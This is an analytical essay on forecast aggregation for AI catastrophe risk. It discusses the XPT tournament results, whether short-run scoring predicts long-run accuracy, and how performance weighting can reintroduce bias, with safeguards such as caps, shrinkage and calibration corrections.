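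Organisers could identify knowledgeable forecasters more easily by asking several kinds of question. They could ask which of two benchmark scores will rise more, because a general belief in fast progress doesn't help answer that. They could include milestones that AI companies have announced but may miss, and ask about economic effects as well as test scores. For example, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, so anyone who expected fast change everywhere would have lost points on those questions. Short deadlines would also help, because they separate people who expect something next year from people who expect it in 15 years.

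The XPT's next results, due in 2030, will be less useful for comparing experts with superforecasters if they consist mainly of questions like the one on AGI, which asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts' Brier score on the question will be better by 0.152, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters' will be better by 0.008. One "yes" would offset 19 "no" answers to questions with the same forecasts, so this question could decide which group has the better total score without showing which group knows more about AI.

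## Whether short-run accuracy tells who is right about long-run risk

Weighting forecasts of catastrophe by past scores makes sense only if people who are more accurate on questions that resolve soon are also more accurate about 2100. The XPT is the best test of this so far, because the same participants answered both kinds of question.

### The extinction forecasts

Experts and superforecasters in the XPT disagreed most, in relative terms, about the worst outcomes. The table combines figures from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* and from Ezra Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

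| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |

Extinction here meant a population below 5,000. The experts' figure for AI was eight times the superforecasters'.

The organisers paid participants for persuading others, for forecasting smaller events that might lead to extinction, and for guessing what other people would answer. Yet four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. In May 2023, after GPT-4's release, the organisers asked a few participants again, and they mostly kept their forecasts.

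The format may partly explain the lack of convergence. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But the later adversarial collaboration concentrated on AI, and its two sides hardly converged either.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern could also arise without such bias, because someone who thinks that only far more capable systems would be dangerous should give low risk estimates for the next few years and high ones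 for the century.

### What has to carry over

Short-run accuracy helps show who is right about long-run risk only if both kinds of question require the same knowledge. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores largely by extending a trend, but there is no such trend for extinction. That risk depends on what AI systems would try to do and whether people could stop them. Astral Codex Ten points out that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic.

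For short-run accuracy to show who is right about long-run risk, the same biases also have to operate at both ranges. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that impatience distorts long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. Suppose a forecaster values a reward 7% less for each year of waiting, and believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening, almost immediately if at all. The reward comes as soon as the event happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. With a Brier-based reward, the forecaster maximizes the reward's expected value by answering about 11% when the deadline is one year away and 19% when it is ten years away.

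The incentive is reversed for extinction. Nobody could collect a reward for predicting it, so the most profitable forecast is 0. The XPT's organisers mostly paid for other things, which should have reduced this problem. But a forecaster's record on one-year questions would not show how they respond to either incentive.

Finally, the short-run and long-run probabilities have to be of similar size. Someone whose forecasts between 10% and 90% are well calibrated may be unable to judge whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit such low probabilities, so both groups' figures could be too high or too low.

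Even if these conditions partly hold, a forecaster's short-run record may do little to predict their long-run accuracy. Forecasters' ranks in consecutive seasons of the Good Judgment Project correlated at 0.38, which suggests that lasting skill explained about 38% of the variation in rank. If short-range skill correlated at 0.5 with long-range skill, one season's ranks would explain only about 10% of the variation in long-range skill.

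### Telling 0.1% from 1%

Suppose Lena assigns a probability of 0.1% and Marco assigns 1% to each of 38 unrelated possible disasters, and Marco's probabilities are correct. There is still a 68% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case Lena gets the better score. The absence of disasters would be very weak evidence for her, since this outcome is only 1.4 times as likely if her probabilities are correct as if his are.

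A single disaster would be much stronger evidence, because it would multiply the odds in Marco's favour by ten. But the organisers would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

Detecting Lena's mistake takes even more questions with Brier scores. The mistake adds an average of 0.000081 per question to her score, and by MacKay's formula it takes about 2,000 questions for that gap to equal two standard deviations of its chance variation. Errors on ordinary questions add far more. Being 10 percentage points off on one question adds 0.01 on average, as much as Lena's mistake adds over 123 questions. An overall accuracy score therefore contains almost no information about whether a person's 0.1% should have been 1%.

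Waiting for the target question to resolve won't show who is right either. Humanity's survival to 2100 is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast for AI as under the experts'. If humanity does survive, a person who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'.

### The missing correlation in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

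If the analysis included all 169 participants, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. The result therefore rules out a strong link between participants' accuracy and their views on risk, such as nearly all of the most accurate participants being sceptics, or nearly all being worried.

It doesn't rule out a link between their underlying skill and their views, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation:

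observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill explains a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation the tournament could detect. If skill explains only a tenth, even a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as 0.15.

The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about weapons, disease and climate technology. Skill on AI questions alone might be more closely related to views on AI risk, but such a correlation could also appear just because people who expected fast progress scored well and may worry more about AI.

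At least one of the two groups' risk forecasts, 3% and 0.38%, must be badly wrong, so the result doesn't mean that they are equally good. We can't tell from short-run scores which one is wrong. Since experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, weighting the groups by accuracy would produce about the same pooled forecast as weighting them equally, which gives 1.7% with a linear pool or 1.1% with a logarithmic one. Weighting individuals by scores unrelated to their views would shift the pooled forecast roughly at random.

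### Predicting other people's answers

XPT participants also predicted others' answers, and those who predicted them more accurately gave lower estimates of risk. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI expected other people's forecasts to be higher than they were.

The sceptics may look better here only because people tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes anyone with an unusual opinion look bad at predicting the group. Suppose the group's median is 1%, Nora believes 0.5% and Omar believes 10%. If each guesses halfway between their own forecast and the true median, Nora says 0.75% and Omar says 5.5%, so Nora is off by 0.25 percentage points and Omar by 4.5. If the group's median were 10% and the actual risk from AI were the same, Omar would guess the median exactly and Nora would be off by 4.75 points.

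By contrast, the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* found that skill at predicting other participants' answers was unrelated to most beliefs about AI systems with experiences, although the better predictors expected such systems to spread faster. The report warns that these predictors may simply have been good at guessing who else was taking part.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Researchers have rarely scored forecasts that look decades ahead. For technology, such assessments are "almost non-existent", according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018). The scoring standards can also be loose. One assessment it describes allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, so a forecast for 25 years ahead could miss by seven and a half years and still count as a success. Open Philanthropy says old forecasts are also often too vague to score.

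The most useful evidence comes from outside AI. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists and well-educated generalists had estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders. The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). The base-rate columns show the score of someone who knew in advance what share of the events would happen, but not which ones:

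| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone's scores were worse over longer periods, partly because more of the events happened, which made them harder to forecast. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was still half what it would have been if they had just forecast the base rate. By the same comparison, the border forecasters' error was a third lower at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25.

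Expertise helped people forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. For countries that did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand why borders move. Forecasting AI capabilities may be more like forecasting nuclear proliferation, and forecasting an AI catastrophe may be partly like forecasting border changes.

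The study had only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on a few cases. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance.

Some evidence suggests that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting. In the study, the group that did better at five years also lost accuracy more slowly. Similarly, according to CXO Advisory, an investment research site, individuals in Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgment who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones. This is the most direct support for performance weights, but the long-term forecasts in the book's main study extended only about five years ahead.

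An algorithm designed to combine forecasters' separate information was the most accurate pooling method at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly more accurate at 25. The researchers suggest that forecasters can use specialised knowledge over shorter periods, whereas their disagreements about the distant future may be mostly noise.

Longer periods also bring in a mistake that a single short-run forecast can't reveal. If an event has a constant yearly probability f, its probability over T years is:

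1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A constant yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century. Most people in the study raised their forecasts too little as the period grew, and the nuclear experts' forecasts came closest to the compounding formula. Organisers can check for this error immediately by asking each person about several dates. The formula needs adjusting if the risk changes over time, as it probably does with AI.

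The study's questions on nuclear war are the closest to those on extinction from AI. In 1997, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. But that outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the others'. If somebody had used one, the experts would have scored worse. For the next 100 years, the two groups' averages were 40% and 42%, so giving all the weight to the better forecasters would have changed the long-range forecast by at most two points.

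### RAND's proposal to weight by AI milestones

RAND's 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would track the accuracy of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, then turn the scores into "credibility weights" for longer-range forecasts. The report calls turning scores into weights an open problem. It also warns that someone may be well calibrated on precise, near-term questions but badly calibrated on vague, distant ones.

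Finding enough questions seems feasible. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed an earlier set of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. But the outcomes of AI milestones are related, so even 200 resolved questions might provide no more evidence than about ten independent ones.

A bigger problem is that milestones mostly test forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and the XPT's groups disagreed more about what would happen next. The median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI would exist by 2070. Even if milestones convinced every superforecaster that AGI was coming, their median would still be a third of the experts' original 3%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already called good short-run proxies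 for existential risk "elusive".

Milestone scores would be more useful for weighting forecasts of when AI will reach a certain capability than forecasts of how dangerous that capability would be. Organisers could split a catastrophe forecast into these two steps, using the scores to set weights for the first and more even weights for the second. They could also add short-run questions about the second step, such as whether a government will restrict a model after an accident or how long a company will take to notice that its AI agent has broken a rule.

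The tournament's organisers could also calculate weights from the six-month questions and check how much those weights improve forecasts on the 24-month ones. If the improvement shrank a lot between 6 and 24 months, that would be a reason to use nearly equal weights for forecasts about 2050. If it did not shrink, that would be some evidence for using the weights in forecasts about the next few years, but still very little for using them in forecasts about the end of the century.

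This takes time that organisers may not have. RAND's report acknowledges that most of its research agenda will become obsolete if AGI arrives very soon.

### What the XPT's 2030 questions could show

In 2030 the XPT will provide a similar test over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether participants who were accurate about the first three years were also accurate about the first eight, and whether those who did well over eight years have different views on existential risk. A strong link between the three-year and eight-year scores would justify using short-run records to weight forecasts for the following decade. It would be much weaker support for weighting the extinction forecasts, which cover 78 years.

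Some of the 2030 questions, such as those on the share of people in the labour force in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, are closer to the disagreement about risk than benchmark scores are. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics expected society to change slowly even with very capable AI, and these questions partly test that. But because they stop at 2030, a sceptic who expects slow change and a worried expert who expects sudden change in 2045 could make the same forecast.

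Other questions can't show which group forecasts better. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so they will be equally accurate whatever happens. Most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were very low, so organisers will learn almost nothing if humanity survives until then. If a nuclear weapon killed or injured many people, that would strongly favour whoever had given it a higher probability, but it would be evidence of skill at forecasting nuclear war, not AI.

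## How weighting can bring bias back, and how to limit it

With equal weights, no single forecaster can move a large panel's result very far. Unequal weights let the favoured forecasters move it further, so a bias in how the organisers choose the weights also biases the pooled forecast.

### Choosing the rule after seeing the answers

Suppose an analyst already has the answers of the five forecasters in the earlier example and wants to give the most knowledgeable one half of the weight. There are several reasonable ways to decide who that is:

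| Criterion | Forecaster it favours | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Best record on geopolitical questions | 2% | 12.9% |
| Most publications | 5% | 14.0% |
| Most years in the field | 10% | 15.9% |
| Highest self-rating | 20% | 19.6% |
| Access to unreleased AI models | 60% | 34.6% |

An analyst who worries about AI might sincerely find the last criterion the most convincing, while a sceptic might just as sincerely prefer the first. That choice can move the result by 20 points.

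Organisers can guard against bias by fixing the weighting rule before anyone answers. They write down the criterion, the scoring rule, any cut-off and how they will handle missing answers. The scoring rule matters because, as Hemming and colleagues point out, some rules penalise overconfidence more than excessive caution, so the choice of rule affects which forecasters get more weight.

A weighting rule can be biased even if it is fixed in advance. In studies that use the classical model, experts or decision-makers usually agree beforehand to adopt whichever pool scores best on the test questions. Hemming and colleagues report that performance weights scored best in 76 of 78 studies, but this was on the same questions used to set the weights. On held-out questions, performance weights scored better than equal weights in 54 of the 73 studies in Colson and Cooke's analysis. A panel that follows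 the usual agreement will therefore nearly always adopt performance weights, including in many cases where equal weights would have done better on new questions.

Organisers can avoid this by agreeing to base the decision on held-out questions instead. They will then need more test questions, since a panel that has ten and holds out three has only seven left to set the weights. Of all the safeguards, this one has the most direct evidence behind it, although nearly all of it comes from fields other than AI.

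Organisers can also compute the weights without seeing the target answers. One person scores the test questions from a file that contains nothing else, and publishes the weights before a second person combines them with the forecasts. This takes little effort, but it stops the organisers from reacting to real problems. In SaferAI's pilot, two experts had misunderstood the question, and blind weighting would have left their forecasts in. One solution is to have someone read the experts' written reasons, with the numbers removed, and exclude anyone who clearly answered a different question.

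Hiding the forecasters' answers from the analyst doesn't help much if the analyst can guess them. Many AI researchers have stated their views in public, so an analyst who picks "works at an AI company" as the criterion may have a good idea which way it will shift the combined forecast. It is harder to guess who will do well on ten unseen test questions.

### Weights that follow money and reputation

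People with credentials in AI often have a stake in the answer. Suppose ten people estimate the chance that AI will cause $100 billion of damage by 2030. Two senior employees of AI companies say 2% and the other eight people say 15%. The equal-weight linear pool is 12.4%. If the organisers give the two employees four times the weight of the others because of their seniority, the pooled estimate falls to 8.5%.

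The employees may be right, and they may know things the others don't. But their employers would suffer if people expected AI to do great damage, and would benefit if investors expected fast progress. Weighting by seniority could therefore bias a forecast of harm downwards and a forecast of progress upwards. Reputation can also bias a forecast of harm upwards, because someone who has spent ten years warning of catastrophe would find it embarrassing to give it a probability of 1%.

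To limit the influence of such competing interests, Saeri and colleagues kept anyone who had them out of the study's design and analysis, though many panellists are named as co-authors. They also published their data, so others can check what the averages don't show.

Organisers who want unequal weights can have the analyst set them using the coded identities described earlier, as long as the analyst never sees the list that links names to codes. This prevents the analyst from favouring a friend or deferring to a famous professor. If panellists declare their interests when they join, the organisers can store those declarations under the same codes and calculate the pooled forecast with and without those who have a stake.

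In a small field, though, an expert's written reasons may reveal who wrote them. Replacing names with codes also doesn't fix a biased weighting criterion. A rule that gives extra weight to company staff will do so whether or not the analyst knows their names.

Scored test questions deal with that more directly, because a forecaster's job title doesn't affect the score. Hemming and colleagues note that such questions can also keep organisers from excluding knowledgeable people who lack credentials. In the reef study, some individuals beat their group's average, but organisers could not have identified them beforehand from their credentials.

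### Who joins a panel on AI risk

People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a study of its risks. That is a problem even with equal weights, but some weighting schemes make it worse.

When there are no test questions, organisers may look for other signs of a good forecaster. Hanea and colleagues used signs such as people's engagement and how extreme or precise their estimates were. They tested these on geopolitical questions and on whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. On these topics, people who put in more effort have no obvious reason to prefer one answer. On an AI risk panel, the people who put in the most effort may also be the most worried, just as the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines were more worried than the rest.

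Suppose a panel has 30 people invited from a list, whose forecasts average 8%, and 70 volunteers, whose forecasts average 18%. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 15%. If the organisers double the weight of everyone who spends more than an hour on the questions, and all the volunteers but none of the invited people do, the pooled forecast rises to 16.2%. If the organisers instead give each group half of the total weight, the pooled forecast falls to 13%.

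Fixing each recruitment route's share of the weight in advance keeps a large number of volunteers from deciding the result. But each invited person then counts for more than twice as much as a volunteer, which wastes knowledge if the volunteers know more. Some bias also remains, because invited people can decline, and those who accept may be more worried than those who don't. Scores on past questions can't correct this, because they can show who forecasts better within the panel but not what the people who stayed away would have said.

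### Scores from a period of fast progress

As the previous comparisons of experts and superforecasters showed, anyone who tends to predict fast progress scores well when progress is fast. Scoring questions about 2030 early makes this worse, because the yes answers are known before the no answers.

Suppose there are 20 such questions, and Petra forecasts 50% on each while Quinn forecasts 80%. By the end of 2026, four of the events have happened. On those four, Quinn has a Brier score of 0.04 and Petra 0.25 (lower is better), so Quinn gets more weight. By the end of 2030, ten of the events have happened and the other ten have not. Over all 20 questions, Quinn's score is 0.34 and Petra's is still 0.25.

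*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events had already happened while their deadlines were still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of positive outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. A set of AI questions with 2030 deadlines could contain a much larger share of such events, and so have a much larger bias.

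The remedy is to score a question only after its deadline. Organisers would then have to wait years to use most of LEAP's questions about 2030. They can shorten the wait by asking for the probability at several dates, because the forecast for the end of 2026 can then resolve as yes or no in January 2027.

They can also choose test questions so that outcomes are likely to be above forecasts on some and below forecasts on others. AI benchmark scores have often come in above forecasts, so a balanced set needs subjects where people tend to expect too much. Personal goals may be one such subject. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined online prediction markets about whether the market's creator would achieve a personal goal. These events happened 9.2 percentage points less often than prices implied a day after the markets opened. For other people's markets about outside events, the gap was 5.5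 points. Based on prices a day before closing, the gap was still 5.0 points for personal goals but only 0.2 for the others.

The company milestones suggested earlier might behave similarly, although a company with a product team is very different from a person trying to run a marathon. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two people who know the subject review the test questions. For AI, it would make sense to pick one reviewer who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress.

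Organisers have to balance the questions before they know the outcomes. Waiting and then giving the yes and no results equal total weight would penalise honest forecasters. If every event on the list has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 on each yes and 0.64 on each no. With equal weight, those average 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by somebody who always says 50%.

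Balanced questions have a drawback even when organisers choose them properly. If AI keeps beating expectations, a tendency to predict fast progress partly reflects knowledge, and forecasters get less credit for it on a balanced test.

If organisers test the weights by holding out a random half of 100 questions from the same fast year, Quinn will do well on both halves, and the result will seem to confirm that Quinn deserves more weight. It is better to set the weights on one year's questions and test them on the next year's, although two years then provide only one real test. Setting the weights on questions about benchmarks and testing them on questions about economic effects is also better than a random split.

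### Separate weights for speed and harm

A lean towards speed does the most damage when organisers apply the resulting weights to forecasts of harm. Take the earlier example of a researcher and a generalist. The researcher gives a 50% chance that companies will build AI capable of a takeover by 2050 and a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do. The generalist gives 10% and 2%. Now suppose the researcher has done better on AI milestones and earns 75% of the weight:

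| Method | Weights for speed | Weights for harm | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool the overall forecasts, equal weights | – | – | 10.1% |
| Pool the overall forecasts, 75% on the researcher | – | – | 15.1% |
| Pool each step separately | Equal | Equal | 6.3% |
| Pool each step separately | 75% on the researcher | Equal | 8.4% |

Pooling each step separately keeps the researcher's record on milestones from increasing the influence of their opinion about harm.

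Even with equal weights throughout, however, pooling the steps separately gives 6.3% instead of 10.1%, because the researcher gives the higher answer to both questions and multiplying two averages loses that connection. Organisers who separate the steps should therefore compare 8.4% with 6.3%, not with 10.1%, to see the effect of the weights. They should also publish the 10.1%, because the drop to 6.3% comes from the arithmetic and not from any evidence about AI.

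### Copying and exaggeration

Forecasters who know that their scores determine their weights may change how they answer, because the easiest way to get a good score is to copy someone who already has one.

In the earlier panel, the best forecaster has an error variance of 1 and the other four have 4 each. Equal weights give the pool an error variance of 0.68, and ideal weights give 0.50. If two of the weaker forecasters start copying the best one, their accuracy improves, so a rule that weights people only by their individual accuracy gives all three the same high weight. This puts 86% of the total weight on one person's opinion, and the pool's error variance rises from 0.50 to 0.78. With equal weights it would have stayed at 0.68, because the loss of two independent opinions happens to cancel the gain from replacing two weak forecasts with better ones.

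Organisers can make copying harder by collecting private answers before panellists see each other's forecasts, and by withholding the leaderboard until the test questions are over. However, panellists then learn less from one another. As a compromise, organisers can compute weights from a private first round, let panellists discuss their forecasts, and then pool the forecasts from a second round.

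Forecasters can also bias a weighted pool by exaggerating. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, discourages this on the test questions because forecasters get the best expected score only by saying what they believe. It does little to discourage exaggeration on a target question about 2100, since nobody will have scored that question when the organisers publish the pool. A forecaster can answer the test questions honestly, get a large weight, and then exaggerate on the target question to shift the pooled forecast.

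Suppose the 60% forecaster in the panel of five wants to alarm policymakers and says 95% instead. With equal weights, the linear pool rises by 7 percentage points. If this forecaster has half the weight, it rises by 17.5 points. Capping any one person's weight at 30% limits the rise to 10.5 points.

DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* describes researchers' concern that a single trader can move a whole market on Polymarket, a prediction platform that sets no limit on positions. In 2024 a trader known as Théo had $42 million in election bets spread over four accounts. A limit on each account would still have let Théo bet up to four times that limit. Similarly, if a panel limits only each member's weight, five employees who all repeat their company's official view can give that view up to five times the limit. Organisers may need to cap each employer's total weight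 as well.

A cap makes the pool less accurate when the leading forecaster really is much better. In the panel with error variances of 1 and 4, the best forecaster ideally gets half of the weight. Capping that at 40% raises the pool's error variance from 0.50 to 0.52. If the organisers have picked the wrong person, the cap lowers the variance from 1.20 to 0.93. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, though the case for a cap rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with real panels.

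### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A cap affects only the largest weights. Shrinkage moves all of them part of the way back towards equality:

weight = (1 − s)/n + s × estimated weight

Here n is the number of forecasters and s is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how far the organisers trust the estimated weights. At s = 0 everyone counts equally, and at s = 1 the organisers use the estimated weights in full. In the panel of five, with an estimated weight of one half for the 60% forecaster, the results are:

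| s | Weight of the 60% forecaster | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.25 | 27.5% | 23.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 27.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 42.5% | 30.8% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 34.6% | 25.0% |

Shrinkage gives up less than it seems to. In the panel with error variances of 1 and 4, it also lowers the 74% mark that the organisers have to reach to beat equal weights:

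| s | Fall in error variance if they pick the right person | Rise if they pick the wrong one | How often they must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 74% |

At s = 0.5, the organisers keep three-quarters of the possible gain and face less than a third of the possible loss. Moving away from equal weights brings most of its benefit early and adds mostly risk towards the end. The forecast combination puzzle indirectly supports this conclusion.

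Organisers can start by basing s on how well scores in one period predict scores in the next. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between seasons was 0.38, and setting s to that value gives a linear pool of 25.2%. A panel with only a few resolved AI questions should probably use a smaller value, and one with hundreds could use a larger one. Organisers can then test their choice on held-out questions.

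An analyst who wants a higher number can get one by raising s. The best protection is to fix s in advance and publish the results for other values too. The organisers of this panel could report 19.4% with equal weights, 27.0% with half-trusted weights and 34.6% with full weights. An official who would act at 25% can then see that acting makes sense only if s should be above about 0.37. If the three numbers had been 19%, 20% and 21%, the choice of s would not affect the official's decision.

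Such a range shows how much the combined forecast depends on trusting one particular set of weights. It would run from 19.4% down to 12.9% if the estimated weights favoured the 2% forecaster instead. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out any error that the whole panel shares. Some readers will quote only the most dramatic of the three numbers, which is a reason to put the equal-weight result first.

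### Correcting the pool as a whole

Since no weighting removes an error that everybody shares, the organisers have to deal with such errors by correcting the pool itself.

*Predicting replicability* combined forecasts of whether 103 published findings, mostly from the social sciences, would hold up in a repeat study. The forecasters were mainly researchers in those fields. Their forecasts had a correlation of almost 0.6 with the results, so they could tell strong findings from weak ones. But on average the forecasts were about ten percentage points too high, both in prediction markets and in surveys. Lowering the pooled forecasts would fix most of this bias without requiring knowledge of which forecasters were better.

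A much larger study of shared errors appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve fields over ten years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) emphasises that, overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the PNAS paper, adds that this was already true early on, when little information was available.

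The platforms did well overall but made errors in some of the fields that matter most. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that they overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall average, so a platform can look well calibrated while consistently overestimating the probability of technology events.

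Lowering every AI forecast because of this would be a mistake. Forecasters on the XPT and LEAP mostly made the opposite error, giving high benchmark scores too low a probability. Within the field of technology, people may expect too much of product launches and company promises but too little of benchmarks. An organiser who applied the average correction for technology to the XPT's forecasts would have made them worse.

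The right correction also depends on how far away the event is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varied with the field, the time left and the size of the trades. Prices in political markets, for example, were often too close to 50%. A formula based on such features explained 87.3% of the variation between groups of Kalshi forecasts when the researchers fitted it to all the groups, but 71.5% when they predicted each group from the others. Corrections therefore carry over to new cases with some loss, even on a single platform, and will probably carry over less well from a betting market to a survey of AI researchers.

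A simple correction adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds of every pooled forecast:

ln(P′/(1 − P′)) = ln(P/(1 − P)) + b

Suppose that when a panel's equal-weight pool was 20% for an AI milestone, the milestone happened 35% of the time. A b of 0.77 turns 20% into 35%. For the panel of five, the same b raises the equal-weight linear pool from 19.4% to 34.1%.

That is almost the same as the 34.6% that the organisers get by giving half the weight to the 60% forecaster. If they do both, the pool rises to 53.3%. This could easily count the same evidence twice, because one year of fast progress may explain both why the 60% forecaster has the best record and why the panel's old forecasts look too low. Organisers who want both adjustments should set the weights first, then estimate b from the weighted pool's remaining errors on questions that were not used to set the weights. They should also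 publish the weighted result before and after the correction.

A correction estimated from milestone forecasts should be applied only to milestone forecasts. AI passing exams sooner than the panel expected doesn't show that the panel's probability of catastrophe is too low, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a separate correction.
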